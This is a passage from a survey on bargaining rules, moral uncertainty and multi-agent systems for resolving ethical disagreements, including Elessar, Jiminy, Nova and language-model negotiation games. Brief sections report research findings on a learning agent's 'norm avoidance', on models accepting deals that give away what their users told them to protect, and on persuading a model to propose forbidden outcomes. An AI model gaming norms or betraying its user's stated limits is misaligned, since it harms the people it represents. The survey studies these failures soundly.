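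The fourth axiom is the most disputed. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) notes that Nash himself had misgivings about it. Removing outcomes may hurt one party's prospects more than another's, and the party hurt more might reasonably settle for less.

*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes a related objection from Kalai and Smorodinsky that, under the Nash product, somebody can lose when the group gets more options. If Ann, Ben and Cem have only W and Y, the Nash lottery gives them 7.5, 7.5 and 3. Adding X doesn't change anybody's best possible result, but Ben's average falls to 7.1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery is the same with or without X.

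However, an option that nobody would seriously propose can change that rule's choice. If the agents must again choose a single policy without lotteries, adding a policy Z worth 0 to Ann, 0 to Ben and 20 to Cem raises Cem's best possible gain to 20. His share under X then drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the rule switches to Y. The Nash rule stays at X because the Nash product of Z is 0.

Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) explain in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* that Nash's axioms extend to larger groups, but those of Kalai and Smorodinsky do not. In their example, three parties can get (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), and each could also get 1 by leaving the others with nothing. The straightforward version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone 0.6, even though the third party could get 0.7 without leaving the others worse off.

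The usual fix is the leximin rule, which maximises the smallest share, then the next smallest among the outcomes that tie, and so on. It picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The same fix works for maximin, which can also waste gains.

Under leximin, adding new options can leave someone worse off. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that for three or more parties, no rule with full Pareto optimality can guarantee that new options never hurt anyone, even if the guarantee applies only when everyone's best possible result stays the same. Roth (1979) had already proved this for symmetric rules in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*.

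A small case shows why. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem each want an errand, and a robot has time for two.

1. If the robot can do only Ann's and Cem's errands or Ben's and Cem's, Pareto optimality requires that it always do Cem's.
2. If it can now also do Ann's and Ben's, Cem must not lose, so Cem's errand remains certain.
3. The same argument, starting from a different two of the three pairs, makes Ann's errand certain, and likewise Ben's.

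The robot would have to do all three errands with certainty, but it can do only two. The super-additive solution, another two-party rule, also fails to extend. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that its axioms contradict each other when there are three parties.

### Moral uncertainty as a source of rules

A similar problem arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is true. Philosophers treat each theory as a party and weight it by the person's credence, or how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true.

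*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The first theory permits only the pie, which Kira would enjoy most.

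| Method | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable theory | pork pie |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | linguine, with 50% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | probably lentil curry |
| Moral parliament | probably lentil curry |

The first two methods ignore how much is at stake. On the first theory, Kira would lose only a little pleasure by eating lentils, but on others, eating the pie is seriously wrong.

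### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

This method scores each option under each theory, multiplies each score by Kira's credence in that theory and adds the results. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) covers this weighted utilitarian sum at book length. The method treats moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty about facts.

One objection is that there is no agreed way to compare scores between theories. Another is that the method can be fanatical, meaning that a very improbable theory can determine the whole result because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

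A common reply to the first objection is to put all theories on the same scale, for instance by setting each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. But the result can then depend on bad options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between counting all animals and counting only humans:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
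| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with a huge number of random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the credences are equal and the rat research is left out, the rescaled totals are 1 for cash, 1 for leaflets and 1.4 for eradicating the disease. With the rat research included, cash scores 1.86 and eradication 1.83, so Abdullah should switch to cash because of an application that neither theory favours. Using the Nash product leads to the same switch if each theory's worst option is the default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that both methods can avoid this by using only Pareto optimal options to set the scale or the default.

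### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose a weighted Nash product, which raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

This rule does not require comparing scores across theories. Its result also stays the same if one theory is split into two identical copies that divide its credence between them. Following the most probable theory fails this test, because a theory can lose first place when it is split.

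The Nash product favors compromise. In one example, two options are each worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. The Nash product picks the third option for any credence in either theory between 0.3 and 0.7. A weighted sum of the same numbers also picks it in that range, so this is not a clear advantage of the product.

The Nash product is also vulnerable to fanaticism. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, while a second theory has 1% credence and scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the default is worth −1,000 on the first theory and −1 on the second, the Nash product picks B, because the gains over the default are almost equal on the first theory (1,001 for A and 1,000 for B), but B's gain is twice A's on the second (2 and 1).

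Many people who are unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals would split the money. The Nash product can justify this, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally highly, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be as happy with the coin toss. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) develops a different kind of internal bargaining, in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant also discuss proportional splitting in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Proportional splitting suits money better than something indivisible, such as a single place in a lift.

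In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least in a form that puts the theories on a common scale. In the later, published version, they leave open which approach is better.

### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

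When each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, a majority has a reason to compromise. Suppose 60 delegates favour A and 40 favour B, and each side values its own option at 10 and the other's at 0. If they all vote for their favourites, the expected value is 6 for the majority and 4 for the minority, so both sides would rather vote for a compromise worth 7 to each. Under majority rule, the majority would choose A and get 10.

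Drawing lots sometimes selects an option with very little support. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They can do this because the delegates are imaginary. Real users' agents would soon notice that no lottery was being held, so a designer would have to hold one or lose the incentive to bargain.

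Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose options A, B and C score 10, 1 and 5 under one moral theory, and 1, 10 and 5 under another. No weights make C the winner. But with equal credence in the two theories, an even lottery between A and B has an expected score of 5.5 under each, so delegates who care only about expected scores would also reject C. The lottery also has a higher Nash product than C. The parliament's advantage appears only if the delegates dislike risk or the rules exclude lotteries.

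A more serious objection is that the parliament can produce a Condorcet cycle. If it meets separately for each decision, it may also make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than another series. Considering all the decisions together would solve the second problem, but this is impossible in practice for a lifetime of choices. Newberry and Ord accept this as a defect, but reply that any method that avoids fanaticism is likely to have some problem of this kind.

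These rules need care when the parties are people rather than moral theories. Credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, and the number of users who hold a view is at best weak evidence of that. Equal weights for users rest on the idea that each person deserves an equal say. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt stress that there is no fact about what would happen if the theories in one person's head failed to agree, so a modeller can choose whichever default gives sensible results. When robots at a lift fail to agree, something does happen, and a user can insist on that outcome.

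### Trades across issues

A group with several decisions to make can let each side win the one it cares about most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to homeless people. Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and in common-sense morality. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score:

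| | Reduce extinction risk | Help homeless people |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 10, −10 | −9, −9 |
| Let two die | 9, 9 | −10, 10 |

Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and much more strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping homeless people but strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny applies the Nash product to each decision separately, with each theory's worse option as its default, it selects a fair coin toss both times, which has an expected value of 0 under each theory. If she applies it to both decisions together, it selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under each theory.

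The Nash product gives different answers depending on which decisions are grouped together, so somebody has to choose the grouping. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback of the rule. Adding the theories' scores avoids the problem if every theory scores the issues independently.

Bundling could help robots even if the choice of bundle is somewhat arbitrary. One hospital patient may care mainly about who takes the lift first, and another about robots staying silent at night. Their agents could trade across these two issues, but would have nothing to exchange if they negotiated only over the lift. With three users, a good trade may have to involve all of them, as in Endriss's example of three agents in a circle who each pass an item to the right.

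Trading one conviction for another may be more acceptable to users than a payment, though some would still object. In the study by Ginges and colleagues, a sacrifice by the other side reduced people's anger at a deal, while money increased it.

### Prohibitions and options that a person cannot rank

Suppose the mediator removes forbidden outcomes before it applies a rule. If Cem's conviction forbids W, the sum, the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all select X, and maximin selects Y. Ann and Ben each lose at least 3 points, however weakly Cem holds the conviction.

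If the mediator instead gives W a very low score for Cem, the rules differ:

- Under a sum without a veto, the size of the penalty decides whether W still wins.
- Under the other three rules, any score below Cem's disagreement value removes W, and a lower score makes no further difference.
- If lotteries are available, the size can also matter under the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because Cem could still accept a small chance of W. With a score of −1,000, a one in a thousand chance of W costs Cem about 1 point. Maximin still picks Y, since any chance of W or X would leave Cem with less than 5 on average.

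Delegates in the moral parliament have to bargain for votes even when their theory forbids an option outright. The theory that forbids pork has 20 of Kira's 100 delegates, so they cannot veto pork on their own. This prevents a minority from dictating the result, but it also lets delegates bargain away a prohibition that their theory treats as absolute.

Convictions can cause a different problem when a user has nothing to gain. Suppose Dora joins the group, and the default already satisfies her only conviction, as do W, X and Y. Her gain is then 0 under every policy, so every Nash product and every smallest gain is 0, and neither the Nash product nor simple maximin can choose between the policies. Her Kalai-Smorodinsky share would be 0 divided by 0. The sum of gains still works, and a mediator using another rule could leave Dora out of the calculation but keep her right to refuse.

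*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a related case, in which one party can gain only if the others gain nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then keeps everyone at the default. Even in less extreme cases, the rule may require the others to give up a lot to satisfy one person's conviction.

Incomparable options are harder to handle because all four rules need a number for every option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that their model and maximising expected choiceworthiness both exclude theories that do not fit expected utility. Newberry and Ord mention that if one theory treats most options as incomparable, then on one interpretation even a tiny credence in it makes the options' expected choiceworthiness incomparable too.

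A mediator can sometimes use a range of values when a user cannot give an exact one. Suppose Cem cannot say exactly how X compares with Y, but considers any value from 3 to 5 for X reasonable. The Nash product of X is then between 126 and 210, which is above Y's 125, so the mediator can choose X without forcing him to decide. If the range were 2 to 6, X's product could fall below 125, and the choice would depend on a comparison that Cem cannot make.

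Rules that use only each user's ranking of the options would not need such numbers. According to Thomson, no two-party rule can depend on rankings alone and still guarantee both sides a gain, but for three or more parties there is such a rule, which is also Pareto optimal and treats everyone alike. It repeatedly narrows a continuous range of possible agreements, so it does not directly apply to a short list such as W, X and Y.

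## Existing systems that reconcile the values of several parties

The rules for choosing a compromise don't specify where a machine gets each person's values or whether those people can object. Elessar and Jiminy are meant for several people with conflicting values, but both calculate a decision from information they already hold, without any exchange of offers. Agents in a third system, Nova, make and revise offers, though researchers have tested it only with two parties. Language-model agents have negotiated in groups of five, but over private interests rather than moral convictions.

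### Elessar: one agent decides for everyone affected

A phone app that posts one person's location may also reveal the location of their companions. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal agent that decides how widely to share in such cases, considering both its user and the user's companions.

In their example, Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home. He is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank's agent can share the location with everyone, with friends they have in common, or only with Grace.

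The agent starts with a list of values for each person, here pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. Each person gives each value a weight, and the agent estimates how well each option would serve it. Promises and prohibitions affect the decision only through these estimates, because Elessar does not force the agent to obey them. The agent then applies VIKOR, an existing method for ranking options by several criteria:

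1. For each value of each person, it works out how much an option loses compared with the best option for that value. The best option loses nothing, the worst loses the full weight, and the others fall in between.
2. It adds up all the losses from an option. Call the total S.
3. It finds the largest single loss from that option. Call this R.
4. It rescales S and R so that the best option scores 0 and the worst scores 1 on each, and combines them as Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R). The option with the lowest Q wins.
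5. If the winner leads by less than a set threshold, and does not also have the lowest S and R, the agent may choose any option within the threshold.

Only four values differ between the options in Times Square, and they produce these losses:

| Share with | Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | Frank's recognition (2) | Frank's security (1) | Harold's privacy (4) | S | R | Q, if k is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
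| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

The agent shares the location only with Grace. If k were above 0.75, the total would count for more than the worst loss, and the agent would share it with everyone.

The method is a compromise between the utilitarian sum and maximin. With one equally weighted criterion for each user, it picks X from the three lift policies W, X and Y, as the Nash product did. Unlike the Nash product, it has no disagreement point, because Harold has no way to refuse.

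Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst loss to an individual, but the formula uses the largest loss on any single value, rather than the largest total loss to one person. If the agent shares only with Grace, Frank loses 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 in total, which is more than the 4 that Harold would lose if it shared with everyone. If the agent added up each person's losses before taking the largest, Q would be 0 for sharing with everyone and 0.67 for sharing only with Grace, so the agent would share with everyone despite Harold's prohibition. As it stands, the method protects somebody with one strong concern better than somebody with several moderate ones.

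It also depends on comparing people's weights, which RobEthiChor avoids. If Harold gave privacy a weight below 2 and nothing else changed, the agent would share the location with everyone.

To test the method, Ajmeri and colleagues asked 58 university students how they would share their location in places such as an airport, a library and a drug rehabilitation centre. They then simulated 580 agents, each with the preferences of one of the students, and compared Elessar with three simpler rules:

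| Rule | Average utility | Lowest utility in an interaction, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| Follow only the main user's preferences | 1.226 | −1.138 |
| Choose the most restrictive policy that anyone prefers | 1.065 | −1.554 |
| Choose the policy that most people prefer | 1.276 | −1.154 |

The most restrictive sharing policy had the worst results, even for the worst-off people. Sharing too little can also do harm, for instance when someone stuck in a hurricane wants to be found. In a population that cared little about privacy, majority choice had a slightly higher average than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar's worst case was still better.

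The researchers set the utilities themselves, based on the survey, and used the same kind to run the agents and to judge them. The simulation is therefore good evidence that VIKOR raises the lowest utilities, as intended, but weak evidence that Frank and Harold would consider the result fair. Frank's agent collects the numbers and decides without any negotiation.

### Jiminy: combining reasons

Weights show how much somebody cares about a value but not why a particular action would be wrong. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a system that uses reasons instead of weights.

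Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system have each supplied norms in advance, and Jiminy links these with what the house has observed to form arguments:

- **Parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police.
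- **Manufacturer:** the house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police.
- **Child:** smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- **Observation:** this smoking is recreational.

Jiminy treats these arguments as a network in which some attack others. The observation defeats the child's argument, while the law's argument attacks those of the parents and the manufacturer and is attacked by both. Jiminy looks for sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that answer every attack from outside. The two largest such sets here both include the observation. One adds the law's argument and favours calling the police, while the other adds the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer and favours not calling them.

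Jiminy chooses between the sets using a ranking of the values behind the norms. In the example, legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. A set of arguments wins if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high, and the reverse is not true. The law's argument rests on legality, so the house calls the police.

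If legality and responsibility swapped places in the ranking, the house would leave the matter to the parents. Liao and colleagues also give a second method, which in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set. Under this method the sets tie, because health is the lowest value in both. The outcome therefore depends on both the ranking and the method of applying it. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect the authorities that certify such products to provide one, or users to choose their own where little is at stake.

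A later version, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, does without a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders. It tries to resolve a conflict in stages, and says who takes priority only at the last one. The example is a smart speaker that picks up signs of an event that could kill many people. The norms are roughly these:

- **Law:** the manufacturer must comply with the law, and a company doing business in Norway must follow the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
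- **User:** a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and one that discovers a grave danger should report it.
- **Manufacturer:** a device that detects such a danger should collect data without asking permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

| Stage | What Jiminy does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder's norms separately | The law favours compliance, the user privacy, and the manufacturer collecting data |
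| 2 | Puts all their arguments into one network | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments | Three conflicting sets of duties |
| 4 | Applies its own rules about whose norms take priority | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the danger |

At the third stage, Jiminy combines the manufacturer's norm about registered companies with the law's norm about the GDPR to form an argument that neither stakeholder could have made alone. In this example, the argument adds to the conflict. But in a variant where the law permits such a company not to protect privacy, the third stage resolves the conflict and Jiminy does not need the fourth.

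The rules used at the fourth stage rank the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data. They also rank the law above the user when there may be a grave danger, but rank the user above the law when there is no such danger.

The duty to report the danger comes from the user, not the law. At the first stage, the user's privacy norm defeats that duty. Once the law's argument has defeated the privacy norm, no argument against reporting remains. The decision therefore overrides the user's view on privacy partly in favour of something else the user believes. Jiminy can explain its decision by tracing these steps, whereas a weighted sum would give only a total.

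Liao and colleagues support the later version with proofs and worked examples, not an experiment. They note that the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially from one stage to the next, so a self-driving car might have to stop early and use the best answer found so far. If conflicts remain after all four stages, Jiminy can leave the choice to the machine or select some sets that do not conflict, but the paper gives no general rule for selecting them.

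No stakeholder makes an offer or a concession, and none can reject the result, although the researchers call it an agreement. Ajmeri and colleagues object that a decision everyone agrees on is not necessarily fair to everyone. In the smart home, the ranking overrides the parents, so not everyone agrees.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Jiminy to supervise a program that learns by trial and error, and tests this approach in taxi simulations. Stakeholders argue over whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding, applies in the current situation. A learning program can exploit this by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The thesis also presents a way to extract arguments from data so that stakeholders would not have to write them all by hand.

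### Nova: negotiating the terms of a norm

Jiminy accepts or rejects the norms that stakeholders have written, but a compromise may need a norm that nobody proposed at the start. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı et al., 2021) lets agents revise norms as they negotiate.

The introductory example is a hospital with three stakeholders. The administration cares most about patients' safety, the legal department about their privacy, and a government agency about national security. A ban on disclosing information without consent could interfere with treatment in a medical emergency. In a national security case, it conflicts with the agency's wish to see patients' records.

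An offer in Nova is a set of norms. Each norm states whether it is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation, whom it applies to, who can hold them to it, under what condition, and what they must, must not or may do. An agent can change any of these parts. In a sample negotiation between the agency and the hospital administration, which in this case puts privacy first, the offers are:

1. **Agency:** the whole agency may see patients' information.
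2. **Hospital:** the agency may not see it.
3. **Agency:** the agency may see it if there is a national security case.
4. **Hospital:** a single government officer may see it if there is such a case.

The hospital has moved from a ban to a narrow permission, and the agency has accepted a condition. Neither has said how much patients' privacy is worth. The agents for the passengers at the lift could similarly agree that a late person goes first only if boarding closes within ten minutes, instead of arguing over whether late people should go first.

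Each agent in Nova gives its values weights that add up to 1. It scores a change to a norm by adding the weights of the values the change promotes and subtracting the weights of those it harms, so it does not need a utility for every possible norm. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and national security 0.2. Limiting access to one officer instead of the whole agency promotes privacy and harms security, so the hospital scores the change at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An agency with the two weights swapped would score it at −0.4.

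The agent links such changes into a map that runs from worse norms to better ones. As the deadline approaches, it concedes by moving back along the map toward worse norms. Among equally good offers, it chooses the one most similar to the other side's latest offer.

The experiment had only two parties. Sixteen computer science students negotiated for the agency against a program that represented the hospital. Seven had to seek unrestricted access, and nine had to seek access for one officer in security cases. Each student faced Nova's strategy and a baseline that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left.

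| | Ambitious goal: Nova | Ambitious goal: baseline | Modest goal: Nova | Modest goal: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the two sides, out of 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Students' rating of the agreement, out of 10 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

Three students in each group failed to reach an agreement with the baseline. With so few students, the differences in scores and speed could be due to chance (for the scores, p was 0.08 and 0.09). Students with the modest goal gave Nova significantly higher ratings and found it more cooperative and easier to follow. But the researchers had told the students what to value. A student playing a security agency has no privacy convictions of their own at stake, so the experiment does not test how people react when an agent bargains over their own beliefs.

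### Language models in scored negotiation games

Language models can discuss a norm in ordinary words, without a formal vocabulary like Nova's. In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a set of multi-party games to test how well these models negotiate. They adapted a negotiation-course exercise in which each party has a private score sheet for a dispute over several issues and a minimum score it should accept.

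In their protocol, one party opens with its preferred deal. The others support it or suggest alternatives for a fixed number of rounds, and then the first party chooses the final deal. The researchers then check whether the deal meets each party's minimum. The games have cooperative, greedy and adversarial variants. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, models of GPT-4's generation could already negotiate in these games without examples. However, a later replication attempt found that the results can depend on the model and the set-up.

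Checking a deal against score sheets doesn't show whether every party consents to it, because a party whose score is high enough counts as satisfied even if it argued against the deal throughout.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, replaced the final choice with votes. In their games, five parties, such as a company, a funding ministry and a local community, negotiate over a project. They must settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns to propose a complete deal and explain it, and the others vote without seeing each other's votes. A deal passes with four of the five votes, counting the proposer's. If no deal passes in 15 rounds, the game ends in disagreement.

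One of the five secretly wants the talks to fail. It cannot block a deal alone, and every game has at least one deal that meets the minimums of the other four. Four honest parties who voted for such a deal would always succeed. The models did so at very different rates:

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
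| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |

An agreement is invalid if a party accepts a deal worth less to it than no deal. The model with the highest agreement rate often accepted deals like this, so a high rate can mean that agents are giving away what their users asked them to protect. DeepSeek's result suggests that such models can reach five-party agreement, at least over interests they can look up on a score sheet.

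### Why deals failed that four parties could accept

Two of the four honest parties in these games were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum. Without information about past games, the hard bargainers played by Gemini rejected 72% of the proposals that met their minimum, and those played by Grok rejected 81%. Among the honest parties' proposals that met the minimums of all four, only about one in ten passed.

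Judging by their written reasoning, some agents rejected a good deal because many rounds remained in which to get a better one. Others assumed that the saboteur would vote against the deal and concluded that it would fail whatever they did. This was a mistake, because the deal could survive one rejection but not two, and theirs was the second.

The responders in Haller's version of unanimous bargaining reason the same way, but their belief is correct. In these games, the belief was false until the agents acted on it, so a rule allowing agreement despite one objection did not prevent the problem.

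Sarker and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents could do better by learning whom to trust. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and after each one, every agent gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1. The researchers compared three ways to set the score:

- The agent counts helpful and unhelpful actions, and a standard formula turns the counts into a score, giving less weight to older games.
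- The agent rates the others on five fixed measures, such as how often they reject a deal that nearly everyone else accepts.
- The agent uses whatever criteria it likes.

By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, Gemini and Grok agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and method. But knowing who the saboteur was did not reliably produce more deals. These are the agreement rates when agents used their own criteria, along with three controls:

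| What the agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Trust scores | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| The same score for everyone, and the advice | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |

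Trust scores without advice made no statistically significant difference. With advice, Grok reached more agreements in both settings, and Gemini did so only when there was a single hard bargainer. Random scores helped much less, so the advice worked mainly because the scores contained real information.

Better advice can also help agents use scores they had failed to use. With one hard bargainer and the counting method, Grok agents agreed in 35.5% of games without advice and in 66% when they had the advice and the same scores.

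This approach would be risky in an ethical dispute because an agent whose user has a firm conviction may repeatedly reject popular deals, as a saboteur would. When Gemini used the five fixed measures, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals, and most were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. If agents learned to discount objections from parties with low scores, a user with an unusual moral view could lose influence by consistently holding to it.

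### Three agents that had to find the same plan

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026) tries to apply guarantees from economic theory to language models. Its system encodes the rules of a negotiation in a fixed message format, and a checker between the agents returns any message that breaks the rules to its sender before the other side sees it.

With two parties, the agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each valued a different good twice as highly. Giving each agent all of its preferred good earns 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly earns 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 trials of each version with two Llama models. With the fixed format, the agents always agreed. However, their successful deals averaged only 75% to 84% of the maximum, so they missed most of the gains available from trading one good for the other.

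In sealed auctions with three bidders, the bidder who valued the item most won every time, but the winner of an auction is computed from the bids, without any bargaining.

In the task closest to a group negotiation, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, each knowing only its own costs. They had six rounds to settle on the same division out of 243 possibilities. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, and that division achieved about 52% of the possible efficiency.

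This is weak evidence of how well language models in general can manage such a task. The researchers suspect that their small, 8-billion-parameter model may have been too weak. They had also given the agents strict formatting instructions in the supposedly free-form version, and they ran out of computing quota before trying the others. They suggest allowing more rounds or letting a majority decide in future. Sarker and colleagues' games differ on both points, with 15 rounds and a four-fifths rule, and some of their models reached agreement more than 90% of the time.

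The checker may be more useful for ethical disputes than the results, because it could stop an agent from proposing an outcome its own user has forbidden, even if the model behind the agent has been persuaded to propose it. The many invalid agreements in the five-party games suggest that a language model alone cannot guarantee that it will avoid such proposals.

### How close each system comes to ethical negotiation in a group

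| System | Number of parties | Conflicting ethical preferences | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobEthiChor | 2 | Yes, as graded profiles | Yes |
| Elessar | A user and any companions, in simulation | Yes, as weighted values | No |
| Jiminy | 3, in worked examples | Yes, as norms with reasons | No |
| Nova | 2 in the experiment, 3 in an example | Yes, but researchers assigned them | Yes |
| Five-party games | 5 | No, private scores | Yes |
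| Three-party division of jobs | 3 | No, private costs | Yes, but it nearly always failed |

None of these tests combines all three features. Nova's design comes closest because its protocol, stacked alternating offers, works for any number of agents. Adding a third party would still cause difficulties that could not appear in the experiment. In the hospital example, the legal department disagrees with the administration about emergencies and with the agency about security cases, but the administration and the agency have no stated disagreement. The legal department could veto any proposal if agreement had to be unanimous, and the other two could adopt norms that ignore privacy if a majority were enough.

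Nova's strategy would also need to change. Among replies that are equally good for it, an agent picks the one most similar to the latest offer. With three parties, it would keep adjusting its offers to suit whoever made the last one, and could drop a concession that the other party needs.

Elessar could become part of a negotiation with a smaller change. Frank's agent could propose its choice to the agents of everyone affected, as a mediator does with a single text, instead of carrying it out. Harold's agent could then reject any option that shares his location publicly, regardless of the weights. Someone would still have to decide what happens if Frank's agent rejects every other option, and not sharing at all would break Frank's promise to Grace.

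Replacing the score sheets in the language-model games with moral convictions would remove the researchers' means of telling a valid agreement from an invalid one. They know that GPT-5.4 Mini gave away too much because they wrote down in advance what each party should refuse. If an agent represents a real person who thinks that the sick should go first, only that person can say whether a deal violates that belief, and they may not know until they see the deal.

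## Misreporting, collusion and privacy

The protocols and rules described so far work as intended only if users tell their agents the truth. The tests of ethical robots assumed that users do. Memon and colleagues describe the exchange between their robots as collaborative, not adversarial, and leave security out of scope. Reichert and colleagues assume a cooperative environment and leave strategic behaviour to future work. But a user who wants the lift has a reason to lie, and a user who sincerely wants a moral view to prevail may have one too.

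### False conditions, grades and prohibitions

The simplest lie is a false condition, such as an invented emergency. In the airport example, Alice's robot gives way because it scores Bob's claim at 7 and hers at 4. If Alice falsely told her robot that she was also about to miss a flight, her conditions would be worth 9 and the robot would not give way. It would also pass the lie on to Bob's robot, which might then yield. In a larger group, the same lie could persuade several robots at once.

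Some conditions are easy to check. Reichert and colleagues require evidence for certain emergencies, such as a scanned boarding pass, and have the robot detect others with its sensors. For claims the robot cannot verify, such as anxiety, they suggest that a later version could reason about probabilities. If the robot assigned such a claim a 60% probability of being true, it might count a grade of 5 as 3, but this would also penalise honest users.

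A user who gives a false grade misstates a moral view. Carla, who is injured, thinks elderly people have the stronger claim, and Dev, who is elderly, thinks injured people do. If Carla grades elderly people at 1 instead of her honest 4, her robot never yields to Dev's, and she goes first no matter which robot opens the negotiation. Nobody else can check whether she lied, because only she knows her honest preferences. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, points out that manipulation has a meaning only if the honest preferences are known.

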